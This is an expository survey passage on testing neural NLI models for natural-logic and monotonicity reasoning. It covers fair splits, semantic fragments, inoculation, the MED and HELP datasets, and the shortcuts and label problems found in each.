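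In MacCartney and Manning's edit-by-edit method, the order of the edits can matter. The method can show that "every animal runs" entails "some dog runs" if it changes "animal" to "dog" first, because "every animal runs" entails "every dog runs", which entails "some dog runs". If it changes "every" to "some" first, it gets "some animal runs", which both sentences entail, so it can't determine the relation between them. Joint signatures avoid this problem and also capture De Morgan's laws. MacCartney and Manning's rules label "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as independent, but the correct relation is negation.

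Geiger and colleagues could now show that the earlier tests were unfair. Bowman's SUBCLASS-OUT experiment withholds every example that combines a particular pair of quantifiers with a particular relation, and PAIR-OUT withholds every example with that pair of quantifiers. The De Morgan pairs are the only examples that combine "all" and "no" with the relation between a verb and its negation. In each case, the simple learner has no entry to look up for the withheld examples.

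This argument does not cover Bowman's SET-OUT experiment, where the network failed on two of three targets, although Bowman didn't provide the labels for individual phrases that the strict definition requires. The verdict also depends on treating each pair of quantifiers as a separate function. Geiger and colleagues derived most of their own signatures from a few basic ones by treating "no" as "not some". A learner that did the same could infer some of the cases missing from its training data, so a test that is unfair by their definition may still be possible to pass.

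### The multiply quantified dataset

Their own dataset uses longer sentences with two quantifiers, all of this form (parts in brackets are optional):

*quantifier – (adjective) – noun – (does not) – (adverb) – verb – quantifier – (adjective) – noun*

The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". Each of the other word classes has 100 invented words, although the paper prints the examples in English. An operator always applies to everything after it. The pattern allows more than 10²⁶ pairs of sentences.

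The difficulty comes entirely from the logic. Two nouns in the same position are either identical or unrelated, and so are two verbs, adjectives or adverbs, so a network doesn't need to learn facts like "dogs are animals". A phrase becomes more general or more specific only through the removal or addition of a modifier. Here is one of their examples:

- Premise: "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock."
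- Hypothesis: "No tall kid does not kick some large rock."

Working from the inside out:

1. "Rock" and "large rock" are in the reverse entailment relation.
2. "Happily kicks every rock" entails "kicks some large rock".
3. The hypothesis has "does not" in front of its verb phrase. "Happily kicks every rock" and "does not kick some large rock" exclude each other without covering every case, so their relation is alternation.
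4. "Every tall kid" and "no tall kid" turn this alternation into entailment. If every tall kid happily kicks every rock, then none of them fails to kick a large rock.

Each pair's final label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. To find it, Geiger and colleagues translated the pair into first-order logic and ran Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, assuming that large rocks, tall kids and so on exist. Since 98% of randomly generated pairs would be neutral, they sampled until the three labels were equally common.

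The dataset has one regularity that a network could exploit. Geiger and colleagues point out that the total number of times "no", "not every" and "does not" occur in the two sentences is always even for entailments and odd for contradictions. With balanced labels, a rule that answers "entailment" for even numbers and "contradiction" for odd numbers is right about two thirds of the time, even though it never answers "neutral".

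### Results on the hardest fair split

Geiger and colleagues can vary the difficulty by changing how much redundant information the training data contain. The hardest version contains only what fairness requires. They drew 500,000 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs from this version and trained six networks, starting from random word vectors. The networks also had to predict the relations between the phrases inside each pair, because the definition of fairness assumes that the learner is given those relations.

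| Network | Follows the parse tree | Processes the two sentences together | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors (CBoW) | no | no | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM | no | no | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Tree-structured network (TreeNN) | yes | no | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM with attention | no | yes | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | yes | yes | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | yes | yes | 99.9% | 90.3% |

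The four standard networks did worse than the counting rule would. The two that did better, CompTreeNN and CompTreeNTN, were custom-built to merge the premise and hypothesis along the same combined tree that defines the task. CompTreeNTN uses the more powerful tensor function. Both still made mistakes, and their results varied between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of almost 8 points either way for CompTreeNN. Both reached 100% when Geiger and colleagues added redundant training data, while the standard networks improved substantially only when memorising was nearly enough.

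Geiger and colleagues blame the design of the standard networks. Three of these networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, whereas natural logic compares the sentences phrase by phrase at every level. The LSTM with attention can compare individual words across the sentences but can't combine these into comparisons of larger phrases. Doubling the size of the word vectors made almost no difference.

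The table is consistent with this diagnosis, since only the networks with both properties did well. But the tree-structured network and the LSTM with attention didn't fit their training data, so some of their errors may be due to poor training. The successful networks also had the right tree built in, so their scores show that a network can learn the local functions when given the tree, but not whether it could find the tree itself.

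### Transformers on the same data

None of the six networks was a transformer or had been pretrained, and pretraining would have helped little with invented words. Two years later, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the hardest fair split, which they describe as English-language examples. BERT scored 88.5% on the test data, and a bidirectional LSTM scored 46.3%. BERT therefore did better than CompTreeNN, and nearly as well as CompTreeNTN, without a built-in tree.

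This partly fits the 2019 diagnosis, because BERT processes premise and hypothesis together in every layer. It also shows that a general-purpose network can do without the hard-coded tree. However, BERT differs from the LSTM in both architecture and pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Geiger and colleagues also used interchange interventions to look for the natural logic tree inside BERT. They took an internal vector that BERT computed for one sentence pair, put it in the same place while BERT processed another pair, and checked whether the answer changed as the tree predicted. For example, if the vector represents how the two object phrases are related, swapping it should have the same effect as changing that relation in the tree. The predictions held on sizeable subsets of 1,000 sampled examples for almost every node of the tree, and on much smaller subsets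 for the LSTM. BERT had therefore partially learned something like the tree.

A model can reach high accuracy without such a structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports two ways of improving BERT's score. Training BERT directly to respond to interventions as the tree predicts brought both its accuracy and its agreement with the tree close to 100%. Adding training examples made by swapping verb phrases between existing ones gave perfect accuracy but very low agreement with the tree. The added examples removed the need to generalise to unfamiliar combinations, so the test no longer measured that ability.

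### New words in familiar patterns

*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) puts new words into familiar patterns, whereas the fair splits put familiar words into new combinations. Someone who hears "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" can tell that they contradict each other without knowing what a blicket is. If a network has learned what "all", "some" and "don't" mean, unfamiliar nouns and verbs shouldn't matter.

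Goodwin and colleagues' artificial language has sentences like "All brown dogs that bark don't run". Its nouns and verbs come in blocks of six each, with the nouns and the verbs both ordered from specific to general. Words from different blocks never occur in the same sentence pair, but all blocks share the same words for quantifiers, modifiers and negation. The researchers trained four networks, none of them a transformer, on 20 blocks (about 52,000 pairs) or 185 blocks (about 479,000 pairs). On new sentence pairs with familiar words, the networks scored between 93% and 96%. The researchers then tested them on 20 blocks of new words, which had random vectors.

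In one test, the two sentences share the same noun and verb, so the answer doesn't depend on what the new words mean. Most relations were fairly easy, but negation pairs like the blicket example were not. After training on 20 blocks, accuracy on negation ranged from 24% for a network with self-attention to 91% for an LSTM-based one. With 185 blocks, the range was 74% to 86%, and the standard deviation between blocks was 12 to 18 points, although the blocks differed only in their new words.

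Two further tests started from pairs with new words that a network had already labelled correctly. One changed a familiar word, such as "all" to "some", and the other swapped premise and hypothesis. After the swap, the networks got only 57% to 67% of the negation pairs right when trained on 20 blocks, and 66% to 84% when trained on 185. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that the meanings the networks assign to words like "all" vary with the surrounding words. These two tests give weaker evidence than the test with shared nouns and verbs, because the first correct answer may have been a lucky guess about words the network had never seen. In that test, a network that handled the familiar words consistently would not have had to guess.

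## Semantic fragments: thousands of pairs from about a hundred words

Invented words give an experimenter control, but they can't show what a model has learned from ordinary text. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) kept the grammar and the computed labels but used English words. In logic, a fragment is a small part of a language with a fully specified grammar and meanings. They wanted to know whether a model can learn a fragment from examples of it, how well a model trained on general NLI data does on it, and whether a little extra training can raise a low score without reducing the model's accuracy on general data.

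### The eight fragments

Six of the fragments test basic logic, mostly with sentences about who has visited whom or what. The other two test monotonicity.

| Logic fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | Dave has only visited Israel | Dave didn't visit Russia | entailment |
| Boolean coordination | Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia | Dan didn't visit Rwanda | entailment |
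| Quantifiers | Everyone has visited every place | Virgil didn't visit Barry | neutral |
| Counting | Nellie has visited Carrie, Billie, … and Arthur (over ten names) | Nellie has visited more than 10 people | entailment |
| Conditionals | Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia | Bill didn't visit Russia | contradiction |
| Comparatives | John is taller than Gordon and Erik | Erik is taller than Gordon | neutral |

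The quantifier example is neutral because Barry is a person and the premise is only about places.

Salvatore, Finger and Hirata (2019), in *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation*, had written the templates for all of these except the conditionals. They used only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction. Their training pairs contained men's names and countries, and their test pairs contained women's names and American cities, so a model could not rely on familiar names. After training, BERT averaged 96.1% over their seven tasks, while LSTMs and similar networks scored between 55% and 58%, with chance at 50%. When they removed the premise or the hypothesis, BERT did no better than chance.

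Richardson and colleagues adapted the templates to three labels and added rules. They again used different names for training and testing. Each logic fragment has 3,000 training pairs, 1,000 development pairs and 1,000 test pairs.

### From a grammar to labelled pairs

The two monotonicity fragments contain 10,000 pairs in total, built from a vocabulary of 119 words, mostly about animals. The generator works in four steps.

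1. **Write a premise.** A simple regular grammar (a list of rules for which kinds of word can follow which) combines a determiner, an optional adjective, a noun and a verb phrase. The noun may have a relative clause or a phrase like "with strong odor" after it, and the verb may have "not" in front of it.
2. **Mark the polarity.** Richardson and colleagues entered the directions of 14 quantifiers and of "not" and "without" by hand. A program by Hai Hu and Lawrence Moss then parses the sentence and puts an arrow on every word and phrase.
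3. **Look up related words.** A hand-written list orders words from specific to general, such as poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal ≤ animal and waltzed ≤ danced ≤ moved. It also orders determiners, such as every ≤ most ≤ some. A noun with a modifier comes below the noun alone. A separate list gives expressions that exclude each other, such as "exactly 4" and "exactly 5".
4. **Substitute.** The algorithm comes from the system that Hu and colleagues ran on FraCaS. For an entailment, it moves a phrase up or down the ordering, as its arrow allows. For a neutral pair, it goes the wrong way. For a contradiction, it applies rules such as changing "every" to "no" in the subject or negating the main verb.

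The program then marks the polarity of each entailed sentence and substitutes again, up to a set number of rounds. Take the premise "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced". Here is what the rules give, with the ending shortened where it stays the same:

| Hypothesis | Change | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All black poodles saw … | "mammals" is in a downward position and becomes narrower | entailment |
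| A black poodle saw … | next, "all" becomes the weaker "a" | entailment |
| A brown or black poodle saw … | next, "black" becomes broader | entailment |
| All mammals saw … | "black" disappears, which makes a downward phrase broader | neutral |
| No black mammals saw … | "all" becomes "no" | contradiction |
| All black mammals saw exactly 4 stallions who danced | "exactly 5" becomes "exactly 4" | contradiction |

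The third entailment depends on marking the polarity again, because "black" is in a downward position after "all" but in an upward position after "a". It can be replaced with "brown or black" only after "all" has been replaced with "a". "Stallions who danced" never changes, because "exactly 5" is neither upward nor downward. The derivation also assumes that there are black poodles.

The simple monotonicity fragment has at most one relative clause per sentence and uses five quantifiers. The hard one has up to three relative clauses per sentence and uses all 14 quantifiers. Both use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The ordering puts "many" below "several" and "at least 3", so "many" here means a large number rather than a large proportion.

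Richardson and colleagues say they can prove the arrows correct, but the labels could still be wrong. Their published pseudocode has at least two gaps. First, it generates neutral sentences from every entailed sentence, not just from the premise. From "All dogs danced" it derives "All poodles danced", and a step in the wrong direction from there leads back to "All dogs danced", which would then be labeled neutral with respect to itself. Second, it replaces words with ones that exclude them without checking the context, so it would label "No dog slept" and "No dog danced" a contradiction, although both can be true. Richardson and colleagues may have filtered out such pairs. Since BERT later scored almost 98% on these fragments, any wrong labels must be rare or regular enough for a model to learn.

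### What the wording gives away

Richardson and colleagues trained three small LSTM-based baselines on the fragments. One took only the hypothesis as input, one only the premise, and one both sentences joined together. They compared these with models trained only on general NLI data, including ESIM, an LSTM-based model with attention, and Decomp-Attn (decomposable attention), which matches the words of one sentence with those of the other and ignores word order.

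| Model | Trained on | Logic (average of 6) | Monotonicity (average of 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most common label | – | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Hypothesis only | fragments | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Premise only | fragments | 44.3% | 57.4% |
| Both sentences | fragments | 52.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| BERT | SNLI | 46.1% | 56.8% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 44.3% | 62.8% |
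| Decomp-Attn | SNLI | 42.1% | 48.4% |

Richardson and colleagues conclude from the low baseline scores that the fragments are not trivial to solve. This is true, since no baseline came close to 100%. But on monotonicity, the two baselines given only one sentence scored about 23 points above guessing, and using both sentences added less than two points.

Part of this leak probably comes from how the words are ordered from narrow to broad. "Animal", "moved" and "some" are all at the top of their orderings, so the generator can reach "Some animal moved" by broadening a phrase but never by narrowing one. The sentence therefore can't be a neutral hypothesis. It also can't be broadened any further, so few entailments can have it as their premise.

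BERT's 62.8% accuracy is 29 points above chance, and leaks as large as those measured with the premise-only baseline would account for about four fifths of that margin. The comparison isn't direct, because the baselines were trained on the fragments and BERT wasn't. A leak could help BERT only where it matched a pattern BERT had learned from general NLI data. Negation is one obvious match, because the generator often makes contradictions by inserting "no" or "not", and models trained on SNLI learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

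A later experiment supports this explanation. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reused the monotonicity fragments but left out the contradiction pairs, because they involve a change of quantifier, which the paper's version of natural logic did not cover. BERT trained on SNLI scored 50.6% on one fragment and 51.4% on the other, about what guessing between the two remaining labels would give. ESIM scored 66.2% and 55.3%, so it may have learned a little about monotonicity from SNLI.

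BERT's low score seems to come from mishandling how "all" or "no" affects an inference, and probably not from a lack of word knowledge. The same model scored 95.8% on Breaking NLI, an earlier challenge set that tests simple relations between words.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and tested on the fragments would have directly measured how much the general habits contribute. GLUE reports that check for its diagnostic set, but Richardson and colleagues did not report one. Without it, 62.8% is weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about monotonicity from SNLI and MultiNLI. There is even less reason to think that BERT had learned the logic tested by the logic fragments, where it scored below the hypothesis-only baseline.

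### Retraining without forgetting

Inoculation, the brief fine-tuning on challenge examples that Liu and colleagues proposed, can raise a model's challenge score while lowering its accuracy on the original data. This happened with their set about numbers, where the fine-tuned models lost substantial accuracy on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues take such a loss as a sign that the two datasets differ systematically, for example in how often each label occurs.

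Richardson and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss altogether, and call their variant "lossless inoculation". For each model and each number of fragment examples, from 50 to 3,000, they retrained several versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. They then kept the version with the best average score on the two tasks:

M\* = argmax ½ · (S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)), where M ranges over the retrained versions M₁, …, M_J

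S_frag is the score on the fragment, S_orig is the score on the original benchmark, and "argmax" picks the version with the highest average.

Suppose one version scores 99% on the fragment and 70% on MultiNLI, and another scores 96% and 84%. The averages are 84.5% and 90%, so the second version wins. But if the first version had the highest average available, it would win despite having forgotten much of MultiNLI. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of maximising the fragment score while allowing only a small loss on the original task. They also warn that versions with poor averages often forget the original task.

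| Model | Logic | Monotonicity | MultiNLI | Average loss on MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 83.7% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 72.0% | 5.9 points |
| Decomp-Attn | 71.7% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 6.7 points |

BERT mastered both kinds of fragment with little loss of accuracy on general data. ESIM and Decomp-Attn also kept their general accuracy when they learned monotonicity, but lost a lot of it when they learned comparatives. Decomp-Attn never quite mastered the logic fragments. Richardson and colleagues attribute its trouble with comparatives to its design, since a model that ignores word order can't tell "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller than John".

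By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, the models therefore scored low on monotonicity because the general training data contained too few relevant examples, not because of a limit in the models. Wording leaks can't explain the new scores, because the baselines that saw only one sentence of each pair scored below 58%.

Decomp-Attn's 93.5% accuracy is harder to reconcile with the idea that the fragments test how meanings combine. Polarity depends on sentence structure. "Every dog saw a cat" and "Every cat saw a dog" contain the same words, but "cat" is in an upward position in the first and a downward one in the second. Decomp-Attn ignores word order and can't make this distinction, so most pairs must be solvable from the words that are present and the words that changed. Bowman and colleagues' earlier monotonicity data had a similar weakness.

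Richardson and colleagues recommend their method as a general way to repair models by finding a gap, generating data for it and retraining. This takes a few minutes, whereas retraining on all of SNLI and MultiNLI would involve more than 900,000 pairs. In their work on the MonaLog system, Hu and colleagues also used polarity marking and substitution to generate extra training pairs, which improved BERT's accuracy on SICK.

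### New nouns, longer sentences and general text

A model could learn a fragment with 119 words by memorising which words may replace which. To check, Richardson and colleagues built a second monotonicity development set, replacing every noun and verb with one that does not occur in the training data. They report that BERT was robust to the change, which rules out simple memorisation of noun and verb pairs, such as "poodle" and "dog".

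The check leaves two other explanations open. The new sentences have the same patterns as the training sentences, with only the nouns and verbs replaced, so BERT may have learned what to do with "every" or "no" only within those patterns. BERT also knew a lot about the new nouns and verbs from its pretraining, an advantage that the networks in Goodwin and colleagues' tests did not have.

Richardson and colleagues also trained models on the fragments without SNLI or MultiNLI. In nearly all cases the models could master a fragment, though counting was the hardest. But they scored below chance on general NLI benchmarks and did equally badly on the GLUE diagnostic set, which covers many of the same phenomena as the fragments.

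The simple and hard monotonicity fragments can also be used to test transfer, because they differ only in the number of quantifiers and sentence complexity. In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, Chen (2021) trained a tree-structured LSTM on part of MultiNLI and on HELP, a generated set of monotonicity pairs, and then added the simple fragment, the hard fragment or both. He left out contradictions, which left two labels.

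| Fragment added to training | Score on simple | Score on hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| simple | 97.8% | 74.8% |
| hard | 73.9% | 93.2% |
| both | 96.4% | 98.3% |

Chen takes these results as evidence that the network generalises to both fragments. Some of what it learned did transfer, but it scored about 20 points lower on whichever fragment it had not been trained on. The drop from hard to simple is more surprising. The hard fragment has the same nouns and verbs, more quantifiers and longer sentences, so a network that had learned the rules from it should do well on the simple one. The network probably learned something more specific to each fragment. This is one network that relies on a parser, and BERT might do better.

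Richardson and colleagues leave open how far models trained on narrow fragments can generalise beyond them. They suggest looking for a match between a network's internal activity and the symbols of the formal system, much as Geiger and colleagues later did with interchange interventions. They also suggest that a model might generalise more widely if researchers kept training it on new fragments.

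*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) studies a related problem, satisfiability, using five fragments that correspond to parts of first-order logic. A set of sentences is satisfiable if they can all be true at once, so a premise entails a hypothesis exactly when the premise and the negation of the hypothesis are not satisfiable together. Deciding satisfiability takes more computation in some fragments than in others, so researchers can test whether models learn the easier fragments better and whether training on them helps with the harder ones.

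### Later uses of the fragments

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, rebuilt the six logic fragments in Chinese, but not the monotonicity fragments, using 80,000 personal names and 8,659 city names. They tested their models without any training on the fragments. The best model, a version of the multilingual transformer XLM-R trained on both Chinese and English NLI data, averaged 58%, where guessing gives a third. Several versions of XLM-R scored above 90% on counting, although it had been the hardest fragment for the English models to learn. On a separate set of hand-written Chinese pairs, the best model scored 66% on monotonicity and 75% overall.

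Chen and Gao (2022) included the English logic fragments in *Curriculum*, a benchmark that covers 36 linguistic phenomena. They measured the difficulty of each dataset by how much better a model predicts the label with the input than without it. The six logic fragments were the six easiest datasets, at 0.75 to 1.13 bits. Monotonicity was the hardest, at −1.57 bits, which means the model's predictions were worse with the sentences than without them.

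This seems to conflict with the finding that BERT easily learns monotonicity, but Richardson and colleagues took their training and test pairs from the same generator, whereas Chen and Gao trained on HELP and tested on other data. Chen and Gao list both MED and the semantic fragments as sources of the monotonicity test, but the test has 5,382 pairs, exactly the size of MED, so it may not contain any fragment pairs. They also tried inoculating RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with up to 1,000 examples per label, but its accuracy on monotonicity stayed low.

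Adding the fragments to the tree-structured network's training data had mixed effects on its MED score, which measures performance on monotonicity pairs from another source. The network scored 75.7% before Chen added any fragments. Adding the simple fragment raised this to 81.5%, adding the hard one lowered it to 73.3%, and adding both left it almost unchanged at 75.4%.

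## MED and HELP: wider vocabulary and everyday sentences

MED (Monotonicity Entailment Dataset), the test set on which Chen measured the mixed effects of the fragments, has a vocabulary of about 4,000 words, compared with 119 in the monotonicity fragments. Yanaka and colleagues built it in 2019 because FraCaS and GLUE together had only 130 monotonicity items. MED has 5,382 pairs. Crowdworkers produced 4,068 by editing sentences from an existing corpus. The other 1,314 are expert items, with 1,184 taken from eleven publications in linguistics and logic and the rest from GLUE and FraCaS.

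### From a parsed corpus to labelled pairs

The crowdworkers didn't need to know any semantics, because a program decided which phrases they could change. The work went as follows.

1. Yanaka and colleagues took sentences of more than five words from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a corpus that includes grammatical analyses. A parser built a tree for each sentence, and ccg2mono, a program by Hu and Moss, marked the polarity of every phrase.
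2. Workers saw a sentence with one of the marked phrases underlined and replaced that phrase with something more specific, in three different ways. In "Tom hardly ever listens to music", for example, "music" became "rock 'n' roll". This produced 15,339 pairs.
3. The polarity determined the label. Every edit made a phrase narrower, so an edit in a downward position gave an entailment and an edit in an upward position gave a non-entailment.
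4. In a second task, three workers judged each pair as "entailment", "non-entailment" or "unnatural". Yanaka and colleagues kept a pair only if all three gave the computed label.
5. They then swapped premise and hypothesis where this reversed the label. They did not swap pairs in which a worker had used a synonym, such as "kid" for "child".

Without the swaps, every downward crowd pair would be an entailment and every upward one a non-entailment, and a model could get them all right by spotting words like "no". The finished set, including the expert items, has both labels in both directions:

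| Direction | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
| Neither | 15 | 277 | 292 |

### What the agreement filter means

All three workers gave the computed label for only 3,354 of the 15,339 pairs, or 21.9%. For 3,650 pairs, none of them did.

| Workers who gave the computed label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs |
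| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1,069 | 2,285 |
| Two | 1,814 | 2,301 |
| One | 2,295 | 1,915 |
| None | 1,998 | 1,652 |

Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with reasoning. A worker who rejected "Tom doesn't live in yes" as unnatural counted as disagreeing with the label. The label could also be wrong, because ccg2mono makes mistakes. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) tested ccg2mono on 56 sentences with polarity marked by hand. The tool marked 78% of the important words correctly, but got all of them right in only half of the sentences. Several of those sentences are deliberately tricky, so it probably did better on MED's premises. The remaining disagreements come from people who read a natural sentence with a correct label and missed a valid inference or drew an invalid one. Yanaka and colleagues' counts do not separate the three causes,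 so 21.9% does not measure human accuracy.

The filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the pairs that people find hard. People score 100% on the remaining pairs by construction, although fewer than half of all the individual judgements matched the computed labels. We therefore can't conclude from a low score on MED that a model reasons worse than people do, unless someone tests new people on the final set.

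The filter also kept 28% of the downward pairs and 15% of the upward ones. At this stage, the right answer to every downward pair was "entailment", so a worker who tended to give that answer would have approved downward pairs without paying attention to the "no" or the "hardly". This may explain part of the gap.

Nobody validated the swapped pairs in their new order, and about 1,300 of the crowd pairs have a label that the computation could not have given them before swapping. MED's paper gives an example of upward entailment in which "He approached the boy reading a magazine" entails "He approached the boy reading a book". Since workers only made phrases narrower, one of them must have changed "book" to "magazine" before the pair was swapped. The validators then correctly judged that reading a book does not entail reading a magazine. That judgment is correct whether or not magazines are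 books, so their agreement is not evidence for the reverse inference, which fails on the usual meaning of "book".

Another example has the premise "You don't like love stories and sad endings" and the hypothesis "You don't like love stories". MED labels it non-entailment, because strictly the premise only denies that you like both. Most people would take the premise to mean that you like neither. Yanaka and colleagues checked which pairs could have their premise and hypothesis swapped, but they didn't exclude these two pairs.

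### Scores in 2019

Yanaka and colleagues tested models trained on general NLI data, counting "contradiction" and "neutral" answers as non-entailment. Besides ESIM, Decomp-Attn and BERT, they tested BiMPM, which compares the two sentences word by word in both directions, and KIM, which adds word relations from a knowledge base. All five models are now old.

| Model | Trained on | All | Upward | Downward | Upward plus downward | Neither |
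| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 54.6% | 53.5% | 57.6% | 111.1 | 27.4% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 53.8% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 116.3 | 41.8% |
| Decomp-Attn | SNLI | 51.4% | 66.1% | 42.1% | 108.2 | 64.4% |
| KIM | SNLI | 48.0% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 109.1 | 53.1% |
| BERT | SNLI | 45.8% | 50.1% | 46.8% | 96.9 | 7.5% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 44.7% | 82.7% | 22.8% | 105.5 | 52.7% |

The overall scores are close to the 50.4% that a model would get by always answering "entailment". BERT trained on MultiNLI had the best upward score and the worst downward score, and models that did better in one direction generally did worse in the other.

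A model would produce this pattern if it noticed whether a phrase became broader or narrower but ignored the operators around it. It would give the same answer to the same edit in an upward and a downward context, and one of the two answers would be wrong. Given MED's mix of labels, its upward and downward scores would add up to about 100, whichever answers it preferred. The six sums in the table run from 97 to 116, compared with 200 for a perfect model. BERT trained on MultiNLI gets 105.5, so its 82.7% on upward pairs is little evidence that it understands upward contexts.

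Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on the hypotheses of MultiNLI alone. It scored 24.4% on MED, and they concluded that models cannot predict MED's labels from the hypothesis. But on a test with two labels, a score this far below 50% means that the hypothesis's wording does predict the label, in the opposite direction from the training data. If they scored this model like the others, reversing all its answers would give 75.6%.

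Negation probably explains much of this. *Assessing Monotonicity Reasoning in Dutch through Natural Language Inference* (Wijnholds, 2023) translated MED into Dutch and counted the pairs with a negation word. Negation words appeared in 84.2% of the downward pairs and 22.5% of the upward ones, and in 69.8% of the entailments and 47.8% of the non-entailments. At these rates, a rule that answers "entailment" whenever there is a negation word and "non-entailment" otherwise would score about 61%, higher than any model in the table. A model that has learned from SNLI to treat negation as a sign of contradiction would do the reverse. Its low score on downward pairs would then reflect both this habit and the assumption that every context is upward, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

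### HELP, a training set of mostly downward pairs

A model may fail on downward pairs because its training data contains very few of them. To test this, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built *HELP*, a set of about 36,000 training pairs generated without crowdworkers. They took sentences with operators such as "every", "no", "without" or "if" from the Parallel Meaning Bank, the corpus also used for MED. A program found each operator's arguments and their polarity. It then either replaced a word with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of word relations, or deleted a modifier or part of a conjunction. Swapping the two sentences gave a second pair with the other label.

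HELP has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward ones. The rest involve "and", "or" or operators that are neither upward nor downward. Its vocabulary is about 15,000 words. The automatic replacements produced some odd English, and Yanaka and colleagues judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural. One of these pairs has the premise "You have no driving happening", because WordNet lists "happening" as a broader term for "experience". They kept such pairs because HELP was meant for training, not testing.

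Adding HELP to BERT's MultiNLI training data raised its downward score on MED from 22.8% to 70.3% and its overall score from 44.7% to 71.6%, but lowered its upward score from 82.7% to 76.0%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI itself fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Its correlation score on the 30 downward GLUE items rose from −67.5 to 29.8. Half a million pairs of Geiger and colleagues' multiply quantified sentences helped far less, raising BERT's correlation on the GLUE items from 17.8 to 26.3, while HELP raised it to 51.2. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that those pairs helped less because they never require a model to know how word meanings are related, such as that a sunflower is a flower.

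The large gain on MED shows that much of the original failure was due to the training data, as inoculation had shown for the fragments. But MED and HELP share a source corpus and use similar methods of marking polarity, so training on HELP was unusually good preparation for MED.

Yanaka and colleagues then trained BERT on between 50 and 5,000 HELP pairs from one direction only. Adding upward examples made BERT better at upward pairs and worse at downward ones, and adding downward examples had the opposite effect. In a third experiment, they kept the total at 5,000 and varied the mix. Once more than half of the training pairs were downward, BERT did better on downward pairs than on upward ones. They conclude that performance depends on the majority direction in the training data and that the models may not capture how operators relate to their arguments. They also suggest that MultiNLI, which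 is more than ten times the size of HELP, kept the upward score from falling further.

### One flip instead of two

MED has 240 upward pairs in which the changed phrase is under two downward operators. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". The reversals from "every" and "not" cancel, so "tall man" can become "man".

BERT's score on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% when it trained on HELP. It seems to have learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contains a downward word, however many such words there are. A score of 28.7% means that it usually gave the answer that would be right with a single reversal. If it had computed polarity, the two reversals would have cancelled and its score should have been high, and if it had been guessing, it should have scored around 50%. The earlier 74.2% doesn't show that BERT computed polarity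 either, because a model that treats every context as upward also gets double reversals right.

These 240 pairs, whose sentences contain two reversals, account for almost all of the upward loss. On the other 1,580 upward pairs, BERT scored about 84% without HELP and 83% with it. So with MultiNLI in the training data, HELP barely changed BERT's accuracy on simple upward inferences.

The pairs that involve "and" and "or" point to a second shortcut. In the table, "shorter" and "longer" refer to the hypothesis.

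| Type of pair | Valid inference | Without HELP | With HELP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward, "and" | to the shorter sentence | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Upward, "or" | to the longer sentence | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, "and" | to the longer sentence | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| Downward, "or" | to the shorter sentence | 80.4% | 40.6% |

"Every man sang" entails the longer sentence "Every man sang or danced", although the context is upward. Before training on HELP, BERT did well when the shorter sentence followed from the longer one and badly when the reverse was true, whatever the direction of the context. In most of HELP's downward pairs, the longer or more specific sentence follows. Training on them halved BERT's score on downward pairs with "or", which it had been getting right. BERT apparently learned when a longer sentence follows, without distinguishing length from specificity.

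HELP does contain some double reversals. Its paper illustrates the downward pairs with "If there's no water, there's no whisky", where "facility" replaces "water" (presumably in the sense of a water supply). But "water" is under both "if" and "no", so its position is actually upward. Yanaka and colleagues do not say how many such pairs there are. If there are few, BERT may not have had enough examples to learn that two reversals cancel, and the 28.7% would reflect this training mix rather than a limit on what BERT can learn.

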